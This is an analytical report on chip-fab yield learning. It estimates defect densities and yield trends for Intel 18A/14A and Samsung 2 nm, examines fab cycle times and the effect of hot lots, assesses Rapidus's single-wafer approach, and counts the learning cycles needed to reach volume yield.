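By mid-2026, outside estimates of 18A's yield ranged widely. The Morgan Stanley figure in Chen's thread was 50%, which an analyst relayed on social media without a chip size. In early July, BlueFin Research Partners told clients that Intel had resolved the variation in yield between wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* points out that wafers can become more alike while their average D0 or parametric yield remains poor. BlueFin's note therefore doesn't justify TechSpot's inference that D0 had probably reached the lower end of the 0.1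 to 0.2 range.

The table puts these figures on a common basis, assuming they all refer to the Panther Lake tile. Values in brackets are converted using the Poisson model, in which all yield loss comes from random defects.

| Date | Origin | Yield | D0 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Intel | (at least 63%) | below 0.40 |
| Late 2024 | Reuters' sources | 5% | (2.6) |
| Summer 2025 | Reuters' sources | 10% | (2.0) |
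| About June 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 50% | (0.6) |
| July 2026 | TechSpot's inference | (89%) | about 0.1 |

The rows don't form a learning curve, and even the three reported yields are hard to reconcile with Intel's figure of 7% growth a month. At that rate, a yield of 10% in July 2025 would have grown to only 21% by June 2026. Reaching 50% by then would have taken growth of almost 16% a month. Working backwards at 7% a month from 50% in May 2026 gives 22% for May 2025, about twice what Reuters reported for that summer. The anonymous participant explained that Intel measures yield at wafer sort, the electrical test before packaging. If Reuters' sources counted only chips that met the full specification, Intel's and Reuters' figures could both be right.

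Intel's latest statements give costs instead of yields. In *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Tan and Zinsner (2026) told investors in July that yields were ahead of expectations and that the main version of Panther Lake cost about half as much to make as at the start of the year. Six months of growth at 7% a month would increase the number of good tiles per wafer by half, which would cut the cost of each tile by a third. Zinsner also said that shorter cycle times and larger factory scale had reduced the cost of each wafer, which could account for the rest of the drop. The cost figure is therefore consistent with growth of 7% a month but isn't enough to confirm that rate.

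### Does 14A benefit from what Intel learned on 18A?

On 26 August 2026, Zinsner told an investor conference that defect density on 14A, the node after 18A, was falling faster than planned and faster than on any Intel node since 22 nm. International Business Times' *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026) explains that he was comparing the speed of improvement about two years before mass production, not the level of D0. The article also notes that inspection equipment has improved since the early 2010s, which changes how many defects a fab detects. Zinsner gave no figures in the reported remarks, and speed by itself can mislead because a node that starts with more defects has more easy ones to remove.

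Pitzer's plausible explanation for the progress is that Intel had to introduce gate-all-around transistors and backside power at the same time on 18A, while 14A uses the second generation of both. Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress* quotes him describing 14A's yield and performance as "significantly further ahead" than 18A's at a similar point. Intel had made the same argument for 18A. It first combined the two features on a node called 20A, and Sell credited that work with helping to prepare for 18A.

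If engineers can carry over what they learn, a new node needs fewer learning cycles. For instance, they already know which etch steps damage the transistors and which test structures reveal the damage. Machines and inspection recipes may carry over too. But each node has smaller features and new process steps, which can fail in ways the previous node never did.

Intel's history is a counterexample. 22 nm was its first node with FinFETs and became its highest-yielding process, while 14 nm used the second generation of the same transistor and had problems for years. Experience with the transistor evidently didn't help enough with whatever else was new. SemiWiki reported hearing that the difficulty was double patterning, which prints a single layer with two masks to get finer lines. 14A may have a similar weak point, since it changes how power reaches the transistors from the back of the wafer.

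18A's results also suggest caution about favorable defect density figures. Its D0 was below 0.40 more than a year before launch, yet its product yields seem to have been poor for most of the time until launch. TrendForce reported in July 2026 that Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, also considered 14A ahead of schedule on transistor performance and on the yield of a 256-megabit SRAM. If he is right, 14A may avoid the parametric losses that 18A apparently suffered, although a memory test chip is much simpler than a processor.

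Two websites have published absolute defect densities (D0) for Intel's 14A process, but neither names a source. WhatPSU's *Intel Achieves Strong Q2 2026 Growth and Accelerates 14A Node Production Timeline* gave a D0 of 0.5 in its account of Intel's July results, with a goal of 0.1 by volume production in 2028. Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* dated the 0.5 to June 2026 and gave a much earlier goal of 0.1 to 0.2 by the first quarter of 2027. Intel's prepared remarks on its July results contain no D0 figures, so these numbers are unconfirmed.

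Digital Citizen's version would require D0 to halve every 1.3 to 2.3 quarters. That rate isn't implausible, but it comes from a reported plan rather than a result, and the 14 nm forecasts show how far behind schedule such plans can fall.

Even if 14A's lead over 18A is real, it may not all come from shared technology. Zinsner told investors that Intel had begun sharing more manufacturing data with its suppliers after Tan took over, and that this had made a dramatic difference to yields. Another participant in Chen's thread claimed that Tan had also brought in PDF Solutions, a yield analysis company. Both changes would help engineers learn more from each wafer on any node. Intel hasn't published anything that separates their effect from the benefit of already having built an 18A transistor.

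### Samsung's reported yields

Samsung introduced gate-all-around transistors at 3 nm in 2022, before either of its rivals did. The Korean newspaper Chosun Biz reported that the node's yield was only 50% after three years of mass production, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Exynos 2600 Reportedly Enters Prototype Mass Production, Targets 50% Yield* (2025).

The same article put the yield of early 2 nm test production, in the first months of 2025, at around 30%. Samsung was aiming for more than 50% on the Exynos 2600, the phone processor that was to be its first 2 nm product. The chip went into mass production in the fourth quarter. Reports from that winter disagree about how well it yielded:

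| Date of report | 2 nm yield | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 37% | Earlier report cited by SamMobile |
| December 2025 | About 60% or higher | Industry sources cited by Aju News |
| January 2026 | Above 50% | ZDNet Korea |

The November and January figures come from SamMobile (2026), and the December one from TrendForce's *Samsung Unveils Exynos 2600* (2025). A reporter who knew of a 60% yield would be unlikely to describe it as "above 50%", though the phrase doesn't rule it out. The sources may have seen different batches of wafers or used different pass criteria.

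None of these reports gives a chip size, so D0 can't be calculated from them. They could still give its rate of improvement, because under the Poisson model the size cancels out when two yields refer to the same chip. If yield rose from 30% to 50% over about a year, D0 fell by 42%, which is a halving every 15 months. If yield rose to 60% instead, D0 halved every ten months. The later figures of 37% in November and 60% in December can't be successive points on one curve, because Samsung would have had to nearly halve its D0 in about a month, less time than a lot needs to get through the fab.

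The reports support a rough comparison between the two nodes. Samsung's first gate-all-around node apparently took about three years of mass production to reach 50% yield, and its 2 nm node got there within a few months. Learning carried over from one generation to the next would explain the difference, but so would a smaller chip or a decision to delay mass production until yield was higher.

### How reliable are press reports of yield?

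Most yield figures in the press reach the public through several intermediaries. TrendForce took its account of the Exynos 2600's trial production from SammyGuru, which took it from the Korean outlet New Daily. The many articles about Panther Lake's 10% yield all rely on one Reuters report, so they don't corroborate it. Later articles seldom include details such as the chip's size, the test stage and the pass criteria, which the original source may not have given either.

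The people who supply the numbers may also have an interest in them. A supplier, customer or competitor can gain from a rumour that a node is failing, and a company chooses when to respond and which figures to publish. Irrational Analysis observed that Intel published 18A's D0 on the same day as a negative Reuters story. The figure may still be correct, but Intel could have chosen D0 because it looked better than product yield.

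Leaving out the chip size can mislead readers the most. In December 2024, TechPowerUp relayed a report from the Korean newspaper Chosun that 18A yielded only 10%, and connected it with tests by Broadcom, which makes network processors. A 10% yield on Broadcom's chip could have been consistent with Intel's D0 of 0.40, although many readers took the report as proof that Intel's figure was false. At that D0, the Poisson model predicts a 10% yield for a chip of 5.8 cm², and Murphy's model predicts it for one of 7.5 cm². Large network processors can be about that size. On the much smaller Panther Lake tile, a 10% yield would mean that most of the losses came from something other than random defects.

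## How long does one full-flow cycle take, and how far can it be shortened?

Yield figures show how much a node improves per month or per quarter. Converting that into learning cycles also requires the length of a cycle, which chipmakers keep secret but outsiders can estimate from the number of mask layers. For a current leading-edge process, a full-flow cycle probably takes four to five months, and machines work on the wafers for only a fifth to a third of their time in the fab.

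### Layers, processing and waiting

Cycle time is roughly the number of mask layers multiplied by the average days per layer. In 2017, Leachman told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs typically needed 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best ones 0.8. EmbeddedRelated collected other published figures, most of them between 1 and 2 days, and considers the upper part of that range more likely. A 2010 survey of 300 mm fabs is an outlier, with an average of 2.5 days.

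Leading-edge processes have perhaps 80 layers. Outside estimates for N5 are about 75, while *Understanding Lead Times*, from the electronic components trade association ECIA, gives over 100 for the most advanced processors. Eighty layers take 120 days at 1.5 days per layer, 80 days at 1 day per layer, and 160 days at 2 days per layer. The US Semiconductor Industry Association gives 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days) for advanced processes, so 120 days is a reasonable middle value.

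Days per layer is a crude measure because some layers take much longer than others. If a fab prints a layer with two masks instead of one, that layer takes about twice as long. EUV removes some of this repetition, and Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that it could save at least a month at 7 nm. Cycle time also falls as a process matures, so early learning cycles may take more than 120 days unless the fab gives development wafers priority.

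The industry divides a lot's total time in the fab by the time it would need if it never had to queue, to separate processing from waiting. This ratio is typically between 3 and 5, according to EmbeddedRelated. A 120-day cycle would then consist of 24 to 40 days of processing and 80 to 96 days of waiting. The underlying data are mostly from the 1990s and 2000s. One fab had a ratio as low as about 2.5, which would mean 48 days of processing.

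Even the processing time includes some waiting. Leachman says a scanner may need only a minute per wafer, but 45 minutes can pass before a robot can take the finished lot away. The 24 to 40 days are therefore a minimum for a standard lot of 25 wafers, and a smaller lot could finish faster. Other steps are slow because of the physics. Growing a thick oxide layer takes several hours even at more than 1,000 °C, and engineers at the Malaysian chipmaker SilTerra described furnace steps of 8 to 12 hours.

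### Why wafers wait

Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, a fab's average cycle time in a steady state equals the number of lots in progress divided by the number started per unit of time. In an example from the equipment maker KLA-Tencor, a fab has 12,000 lots in progress and starts 4,000 a month, so each lot takes three months on average. If the fab could keep the same output with 6,000 lots in progress, each would take six weeks.

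The difficulty is that machines break down and lots arrive irregularly. Without a queue in front of it, an expensive machine would often have nothing to do, and it can't make up the lost time later. Kingman's formula gives the approximate average wait at a single machine:

W ≈ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(ca² + cs²) / 2] × s

Here s is the average processing time and ρ is the share of time the machine is busy. ca and cs measure how irregular the arrivals and the processing times are, each as a standard deviation divided by its mean. If both are 1, the middle factor is also 1, and a lot waits 1 average processing time at a machine that is busy 50% of the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

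Data from a real fab show a similar pattern. *A Study on the Impact of Lot Priorities on Cycle Times* (Wartelle, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues, 2023) simulated 20 machines at STMicroelectronics' fab in Crolles, France, using the actual arrivals of about 17,500 lots over two weeks. At the least busy machine, in use 38% of the time, lots needed 14 minutes of processing and spent 23 minutes in total. At the busiest, in use 93% of the time, they needed 36 minutes of processing and spent more than six hours in total.

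The formula is only a rough guide, though. Arrivals at Crolles were so irregular that the formula would have predicted waits almost four times as long as with both terms set to 1, but the average time in the simulation was only 11% longer.

A fab can avoid most of the waiting by leaving its machines idle more often. Lercel says a fab with very low use can run at the pure processing time. But Shang-Yi Chiang, TSMC's former head of research and development, told the Computer History Museum that depreciation makes up 55% of a fab's costs even at an efficient size, so idle machines are very expensive. He contrasted this with a research line that has just one of each of some 300 machines. The slowest handles three wafers an hour and the fastest 300, so the fastest is idle most of the time. Such a line has few queues but a very high cost per wafer.

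### What a hot lot costs the other lots

Managers can give a few lots priority instead of emptying the whole fab. An ordinary hot lot goes to the front of every queue but still waits for a machine to finish the lot it is working on. At a machine that is busy 90% of the time, this wait adds 45% to 90% to the processing time, depending on how much processing times vary. The 24 to 40 days of processing then become about 35 to 76 days. The wait is shorter where several machines can do the same job, because the hot lot takes whichever becomes free first.

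Fabs can shorten the cycle further for a handful of lots. INFICON's *New Metric* describes "hand carry" lots, for which fabs often hold machines idle in advance and may make one person per shift responsible for moving each lot. These lots hardly wait, so they can approach the minimum of 24 to 40 days.

Ordinary hot lots delay other lots only slightly as long as hot lots are rare. In the Crolles simulation, when up to 10% of lots were hot, the hot lots took less than a third of the usual time, and the rest slowed down by less than 10%. Priority only changes the order of the queue, so if a tenth of the lots each save two-thirds of their time, the other nine-tenths are delayed by the same total, or about 7% each. When 27% of lots were hot, the others slowed down by 20%. Wartelle and colleagues studied only one group of machines and chose the hot lots at random, so a whole fab may behave somewhat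 differently.

Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues (2022), in *Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, estimated the financial cost of prioritizing hot lots by simulating a scaled-down fab. They counted the costs of holding unfinished and finished wafers and of late delivery. When 20% of lots were hot, prioritizing them raised the cost of the other lots by 9% if the bottleneck machines were busy 90% of the time, and by 17% if they were busy 95% of the time. The savings on the hot lots outweighed this increase in both cases. When 40% of lots were hot and the bottleneck machines were busy 95% of the time, prioritizing hot lots did not reduce the total cost.

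Average cycle times don't show the variability that hot lots cause. An earlier simulation, *Trade-offs in cycle time management*, found that as the share of hot lots grows, other lots' cycle times become much less predictable as well as longer. Holding machines idle for a hot lot also wastes capacity, so the other lots lose more time in total than the hot lot gains. In the forum thread *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, begun by jms_embedded, one participant called hot lots a fab manager's nightmare because one lot gains 30 days while tens of others each lose a few days and their customers complain.

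Giving experimental lots priority is still worthwhile for yield learning in a large production fab, where experiments are a small share of the wafers. Rastogi (1999) simulated development and production lots that shared lithography machines, and concluded that development lots should have high priority, because removing it would have delayed them a lot and barely helped production. But priority can't speed up a research line in which nearly every lot is an experiment, since there are few ordinary lots to overtake.

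### From the last process step to the next decision

A finished wafer still needs electrical testing. Most published figures for the time after the fab overstate this part of a learning cycle because they include packaging. ECIA, for example, gives four to eight weeks for assembly and final test. Yield engineers need packaged chips only to study losses that packaging causes or that wafer tests miss.

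Failure analysis can take from a day to two weeks. In *Faster learning cycles*, the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson recalls that several chipmakers centralized or outsourced their laboratories to save money, and that the average wait for an answer, once half a day to a day, grew to one to two weeks. A company that waits two weeks instead of one day loses 13 days per cycle, plus the time its engineers need to get back into the problem. Hutcheson says these companies fell behind after the 130 nm node and that most had given up by 65 nm. Slow laboratories were probably not the only reason, since 13 days add just 11% to a 120-day cycle. The delay matters far more for short loops, which might otherwise take only a week or two.

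If the fix is a new machine setting, the next lot can start as soon as the engineers decide on it. A layout change also needs a new mask. In an industry survey reported by Semiconductor Engineering, masks took an average of 8.7 days to make and ship at 14 nm, and mask makers expected 9.5 days at 10 and 7 nm. This delays the cycle only if the mask is for an early layer, because the fab can make a mask for a late layer while the wafers go through the earlier steps.

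Engineers can also save time by storing wafers partway through the process. Chipmakers already do this for commercial reasons. EmbeddedRelated quotes Pericom Semiconductor, which kept partly processed wafers in stock and could turn them into a variety of finished chips in as little as five weeks. To test a change in the upper wiring, engineers can likewise use wafers that already have transistors. Testing a change to the transistors requires new wafers, which have to go through nearly all the steps.

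The table adds up the parts of a cycle for an 80-layer process. The low figure for the time after the last step assumes three days for electrical tests, one for failure analysis and one for the decision. The high figure assumes a week for tests and the decision together, two weeks for failure analysis and nine days for a new mask. The times for tests and decisions are guesses.

| Type of lot | Days in the fab | Days after the last step | Total days |
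|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 2 days per layer | 80–160 | 5–30 | 85–190 |
| Ordinary, 1.5 days per layer | 120 | 5–30 | 125–150 |
| Hot lot at the front of every queue | 35–76 | 5–30 | 40–106 |
| Hot lot with machines held for it | 24–40 | 5–30 | 29–70 |

The work after the last step takes at most a fifth of the cycle for an ordinary lot at 1.5 days per layer, but it could take more than half for the fastest hot lots. A fab that speeds up its wafers therefore also needs a fast laboratory to get the full benefit.

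### Round-the-clock research at TSMC

Chiang considers fast-moving research wafers one of the main reasons for TSMC's success. He represented the company on the board of Sematech, an industry research consortium whose members included Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola. At a dinner, other board members asked him how TSMC could develop a generation in a year or a year and a half when they all needed two years.

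Chiang answered that a generation took everyone about six learning cycles, but that his competitors' research engineers worked one shift a day and his worked three. TSMC's research wafers therefore moved 24 hours a day instead of eight. Motorola's representative had him repeat this to about 20 of the company's research and fab managers.

Chiang now admits that "three to one" was a little exaggerated, because night shifts are less productive. He knew from experience that research wafers moved much faster at TSMC than at Hewlett-Packard, his previous employer, but he calls Hewlett-Packard a poor benchmark. The development times in the story suggest a smaller advantage than three to one, since cutting two years to between 12 and 18 months means working 1.3 to 2 times as fast. Chiang says TSMC also led because it avoided major mistakes, while its competitors made some.

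The extra shifts eliminated idle time at night, when a competitor's research wafers sat still even if every machine was free. If a machine broke down at two in the morning, TSMC called in an engineer at once, whereas an American fab would wait until the next day. A fab can make this improvement only once, so one that already works around the clock has to shorten the queues or the processing itself.

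### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, plans to mass-produce 2 nm chips from 2027 and to compete mainly on speed. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company claims a cycle time of 50 days, compared with a typical 120, and 15 days for hot lots.

It expects to achieve this by processing every wafer individually. Conventional fabs use some machines, such as furnaces, that treat 100 or more wafers at once. Lots that arrive early wait until the batch is full, and then the whole batch reaches the next machine together and has to queue again. EmbeddedRelated simulated a simple factory in which each item should take 94 minutes. Two ovens that each held four items added about 30 minutes, even though nothing broke down.

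Single-wafer processing also makes smaller lots practical, and in a smaller lot each wafer spends less time waiting for the others. It also lets engineers use a different setting for each wafer in an experiment. In a furnace, all the wafers get the same temperature and time, so testing five settings takes five runs.

Slides by Ishimaru (2024), a senior Rapidus executive, in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* support the speed claim with a simulation that A. Koike, presumably Rapidus's chief executive Atsuyoshi Koike, presented in 2000. In the simulation, using only single-wafer machines cut cycle time by 40% compared with a mixture of batch and single-wafer machines, and by 60% apparently when lots held 13 wafers instead of 25. Applied to 120 days, these reductions give 72 and 48 days, and the second figure is very close to the claimed 50. But processes had far fewer layers in 2000,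 and the mixture of machines in a conventional fab has probably changed since then.

For an 80-layer process, 50 days means 0.6 days per layer, somewhat better than the 0.8 that Leachman gave for the best fabs. The 15 days claimed for hot lots is much more ambitious. It would leave four and a half hours per layer, and it is well below the minimum of 24 to 40 days for a conventional lot. Rapidus would have to shorten the processing itself as well as eliminate nearly all the waiting. Smaller lots could help a great deal, but a furnace that takes several hours for a step such as oxide growth is economical because it treats so many wafers at once. Slow steps like this would need either a faster method or many more machines.

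Rapidus's cycle time will also depend on how full its fab is. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reported that the company plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach around 25,000 within a year, and that its costs depend on filling this capacity. A nearly empty fab is fast with any kind of machine, so early cycle times won't show whether Rapidus can stay fast once it has enough customers to create queues.

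Rapidus's first results came from a nearly empty line. According to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025), the first lot started on 16 June 2025, and Rapidus had working 2 nm transistors by 10 July. The article calls this 12 days, but the dates are 24 days apart. Either would be impressive for a new fab, though the announcement covered only the transistors' electrical characteristics, not a complete chip with all its wiring, so the wafers probably hadn't been through a full-flow cycle. If the transistors and any wiring needed to test them took half of an 80-layer process, 24 days would be 0.6 days per layer, about the same pace as a 50-day cycle.

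Rapidus says its method will also speed up yield learning by producing more data. A furnace creates one record of temperature and gas flow for the whole batch, while a single-wafer machine creates one for each wafer. Rapidus plans to feed these records into AI models that look for links between process conditions and results. Ishimaru promises 100 times as much silicon data. He doesn't explain that factor, but it is about the number of wafers in a furnace batch.

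A hundred times as many records won't necessarily contain a hundred times as much information. If all the wafers go through a step at nearly the same setting, engineers can learn little from the records about how other settings would work. Each wafer also has the same number of chips to test at the end as it would in any other fab. Tom's Hardware reported that, as of mid-2026, Rapidus had not published a yield and had publicly claimed only a prototype with the expected electrical characteristics.

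## How many cycles separate first silicon from volume yield?

Chipmakers don't publish how many full-flow cycles a node takes to mature. Outsiders can estimate the number from engineers' accounts, elapsed time, or the fall in defect density (D0). For a current node, these methods suggest roughly five to ten sequential cycles before volume production starts, and a few more before D0 reaches 0.1. A fab runs far more experiments than that, but most run in parallel.

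### What engineers have said

Shang-Yi Chiang's figure of about six cycles is the most direct count from anyone who ran a leading-edge development programme. He gave it to the Computer History Museum while recalling the 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13 micron nodes, so it probably applies to development around the turn of the century. If TSMC needed 12 to 18 months for a generation, six cycles would take two to three months each, compared with four months each over his competitors' two years.

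Two to three months is slow for the chips of that time. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors assumed 25 mask layers for that year's processors, at one day per layer. Even at 1.5 days per layer, a lot would have taken only 38 days, so TSMC had time for 10 to 22 passes through the fab in each generation, but Chiang counted six learning cycles. Simulation, testing and analysis presumably took much of the remaining time, and his research wafers may have moved more slowly than the roadmap assumed. The number of learning cycles can therefore be well below the number of passes that a fab has time for.

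Six is also a rough figure for a typical generation, and some generations went badly. Chiang was the fourth head of research during development of the 0.25 micron node and had five major technical problems to solve. His count also leaves out any cycles needed to fix problems after a node's release. For example, the new insulating material at 0.18 micron turned out to be unreliable in production, and TSMC's engineers worked through Christmas and New Year to put the previous node's material back.

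The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's planning document, set a target for 2003 of raising yield from 30% to 80%. It assumed 29 mask layers at 1.5 days each, so a cycle would take 43.5 days. That allows 8.4 cycles a year, each of which would have to add 6 percentage points of yield. By 2009, with 35 layers, there would be time for only seven cycles a year. The roadmap also included a harsher case, in which four new sources of defects appear every year and each takes a whole cycle to find and fix. That would leave 4.4 cycles for raising yield in 2003 and three in 2009.

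However, nobody observed these cycles. At 8.4 cycles a year, adding 50 points at 6 points per cycle takes almost exactly a year, which is the ramp the planners had fixed in advance for every node. In the 2001 edition, they kept the same ramp but assumed faster wafer processing and fewer layers, which gave 14.6 cycles a year. In effect, they calculated how many cycles would fit into a ramp of fixed length. They warned that each new node would get fewer cycles, and that fabs would need ways to shorten them to keep up the historical pace.

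More recently, the analyst firm Futurum estimated in *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* that foundries used to need three to six months after tape-out to bring an individual product to a commercial yield, and now need about a year at advanced nodes. A year is about three 120-day cycles. At the same pace per mask, a 28 nm process with 40 to 50 masks would have a cycle of 60 to 75 days, so three to six months would be one to three cycles. Futurum attributes the slower ramp to larger and denser chips and to batch processing. It gives no data for its figures, but if they are right, longer cycles alone could explain much of the slowdown.

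### Dividing the calendar by the cycle

Dividing elapsed time by cycle time gives the maximum number of full-flow cycles that could have run in sequence. TSMC's 2025 chart covers nine quarters, which is enough time for about seven 120-day cycles, only two of them before mass production. A full count has to start at first silicon, but companies rarely announce that date.

For N5, the earliest firm date is the start of risk production in March 2019, but TSMC must have had working wafers before then. Even less is public about N3 and N2. For 18A, Intel reported in 2024 that Clearwater Forest, a data centre processor, was booting operating systems. Because that was a complete product, Intel must have had working test wafers earlier. Intel had also planned to learn about yield from its 20A node, so a count that starts with 18A's first silicon would miss any cycles spent on 20A.

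TSMC's A14 is a more useful example because the company has discussed its test chips unusually early. The memory on an A14 test vehicle was yielding nearly 90% by July 2026, and TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) gives 2028 as TSMC's date for mass production. Those dates are 18 to 29 months apart, and the first working wafers must have come some time before yield got that high.

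A reasonable guess for the time from first silicon to volume production is 18 to 36 months. This assumes 6 to 12 months from first silicon to risk production, which is a guess, and another 12 to 24 months to volume production, which Tom's Hardware reported as the usual range. N5 and N7 then took another one to three quarters to reach a D0 of about 0.1.

The table converts these intervals into cycles of three lengths. A typical lot takes about 120 days, a hot lot can finish in 80, and Rapidus claims 50 for its fab.

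| Interval | Months | 120-day cycles | 80-day cycles | 50-day cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's chart, up to mass production | 9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| TSMC's chart, all nine quarters | 27 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 16.4 |
| N5, start of risk production to D0 of about 0.1 | 17 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| 18A, first published D0 to product launch | 16 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| A14, test vehicle to planned mass production | 18–29 | 4.6–7.4 | 6.8–11.0 | 11.0–17.7 |
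| First silicon to volume production (assumed) | 18–36 | 4.6–9.1 | 6.8–13.7 | 11.0–21.9 |
| First silicon to D0 of about 0.1 (assumed) | 21–45 | 5.3–11.4 | 8.0–17.1 | 12.8–27.4 |

The 120 days cover only the time in the fab. Adding 20 days for testing, analysis and a decision lowers the numbers in that column by a seventh. Eighty days may be more realistic for experimental lots that get priority in a production fab, but 120 is the safer assumption for a research line. No leading-edge fab is known to sustain 50 days for most of its lots, so the 50-day column only shows how many more cycles a much faster fab could fit in.

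### Counting halvings of defect density

The calendar gives the same answer whether engineers learned anything or not. To take progress into account, one can count how many times D0 has to halve and divide by the number of halvings that a cycle achieves:

N = log2(D_start / D_end) / h

Here h is the number of halvings per cycle. A fall from 0.4 to 0.1 is two halvings, which takes two cycles if h is 1 and four if h is 0.5. The table gives h for 120-day cycles, calculated from the published and reported figures.

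| Node and period | D0 per cm² | Halvings | Months | Cycles | Halvings per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7, TSMC's curve | 0.33 to 0.09 | 1.9 | 18 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| N5, TSMC's curve | 0.33 to 0.105 | 1.7 | 12–15 | 3.0–3.8 | 0.4–0.5 |
| N5, from the test chip | 1.27 to 0.105 | 3.6 | 8–13 | 2.0–3.3 | 1.1–1.8 |
| N5, from the test chip, corrected | 0.44 to 0.105 | 2.1 | 8–13 | 2.0–3.3 | 0.6–1.0 |
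| 18A, September 2024 to July 2026 | 0.40 to 0.1 | 2.0 | 22 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| 14A, goal for early 2027 | 0.5 to 0.1–0.2 | 1.3–2.3 | 9 | 2.3 | 0.6–1.0 |
| 14A, goal for 2028 | 0.5 to 0.1 | 2.3 | 19–30 | 4.8–7.6 | 0.3–0.5 |

N5 appears three times because its starting point is so uncertain. The test chip's wafers were probably made near the start of TSMC's curve, three quarters before mass production, when D0 was about 0.33 according to Tom's Hardware. The corrected value of 0.44 is much closer to that than Cutress's uncorrected 1.27. The 1.27 is therefore probably too high, as are the 1.1 to 1.8 halvings per cycle calculated from it.

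On TSMC's curves, each cycle reduced D0 by 25% to 30%. N7 improved more slowly per quarter than N5, possibly in part because its cycles were longer. Cutress estimated 90 to 95 masks for N7 and 75 to 80 for N5. At 1.5 days per mask, a cycle would take about 140 days for N7 and 115 for N5, so N5 would have had about a fifth more cycles in the same time.

The evidence for the 18A row is weak, because its starting value is only an upper limit from Sell and its end value is an inference in TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*. If 18A were still at 0.2, h would be only 0.2. Product yield offers a check. Growth of 7% a month would have raised yield from 22% in May 2025 to 50% a year later. If random defects caused all the losses, that would be 1.1 halvings in three cycles, or 0.4 per cycle. This agrees with TSMC's rate, which is encouraging, but the 50% is unconfirmed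 and many of 18A's losses probably did not come from random defects.

Intel also didn't spend all of those cycles on yield. TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026) reported that Intel put performance first for part of that time. A cycle that makes transistors faster may leave D0 unchanged or even raise it, which lowers the number of halvings per cycle even if the engineers learned just as much.

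The 14A figures are the unconfirmed goals from Digital Citizen and WhatPSU. The 2028 goal would require about the same rate as TSMC achieved on N7 and N5. The early 2027 goal would require up to twice that rate, which seems optimistic. 14A will have new transistors and backside power, and according to TrendForce it will also introduce High-NA EUV, a lithography method that prints finer lines than today's EUV.

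Halvings per cycle should also fall as a node matures, even if the team works equally well throughout. If a single fault causes half of all defects early on, fixing it halves D0. Later, ten faults may each cause a tenth of the remaining defects. Fixing one then achieves only 0.15 of a halving, and engineers would have to fix five in the same cycle to halve D0 again.

This matters for the period before TSMC's curves begin, which has no published D0. If a node has a D0 of 3 to 10 at first silicon, a test chip the size of N5's would yield between 17% and 58%, which seems reasonable for the first wafers with working circuits. D0 must then halve 3.2 to 4.9 times to reach 0.33. If it halves once in each early cycle and falls by 0.45 halvings in each later one, a node takes five to seven cycles from first silicon to the start of volume production, when N7's D0 was probably about 0.17, and seven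 to nine to reach 0.1. If D0 falls by only 0.6 halvings in each early cycle, the totals rise to between 7 and 10 for volume production and between 9 and 12 for a D0 of 0.1.

### Why experiments outnumber cycles

A node takes many more than six or ten experiments to mature. Suppose a fab starts one experimental lot a week and each takes 120 days, or about 17 weeks. Over two years, 87 lots will finish. If each lot compares six settings, engineers get results for more than 500 settings. If each lot had to wait for the previous lot's result, only six would finish.

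Yield can rise every month even though a cycle takes four months, because the cycles overlap. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, puts 18A's improvement at 7% to 8% a month. Each month's finished wafers include fixes that engineers decided on three or four months earlier, while wafers with newer fixes are still in the fab. 3DTested's *The panther stalks Intels Panther Lake CPUs set to take off* adds that companies estimate the benefit of a fix before the wafers are finished, using a yield model to calculate the new yield from the expected drop in defects.

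If that forecast is right, engineers can start on the next change months early, but if it's wrong, they have built further changes on a fix that doesn't work. Intel had this problem on its 14 nm process, when a group of fixes improved yield by less than expected. Overlapping the work makes up for part of the delay, but only finished wafers can confirm the forecast.

Engineers can also act on results from partway through the flow, such as the transistor measurements at the first metal layer. Suppose a node needs six decisions in a row, and the first metal layer comes halfway through a 120-day flow. The six decisions take 720 days if they all need finished wafers, but 540 days if three of them need only the transistor measurements. Counting decisions still gives six cycles, while dividing 540 days by 120 gives 4.5.

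The roadmap's harsher case from 2003 assumed that four new defect sources would appear each year and that each would take one full cycle to fix. With cycles of 120 days, fixing them one after another would take 480 days for each year's defects, and yield would never improve. Today's fabs do improve yield, so they must find and fix several faults at once, fix many of them without waiting for a full-flow cycle, or, more probably, do both.

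Companies can work in parallel on alternatives that they may never need. In *AnandTech Interview with Dr. Ann Kelleher* (Cutress, 2022), Kelleher, who then ran technology development at Intel, said that since August 2020 her teams had assessed where a process was most likely to fail and prepared contingency plans for those parts. They also decided how long to keep each plan going and when to switch to it. If a process step fails, its replacement is already partly developed, which takes less time than starting one after discovering the failure. The plans require extra wafers and engineering time for work that Intel may throw away.

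This only works if the process can accept the alternative. Kelleher said EUV wasn't ready when Intel defined its 10 nm node, and that by the time it was, the node's design made it too late to add. She therefore wanted later nodes to allow a change of lithography. Some early choices affect so many other steps that reversing them means repeating much of the development, however many experiments a fab can run in parallel.

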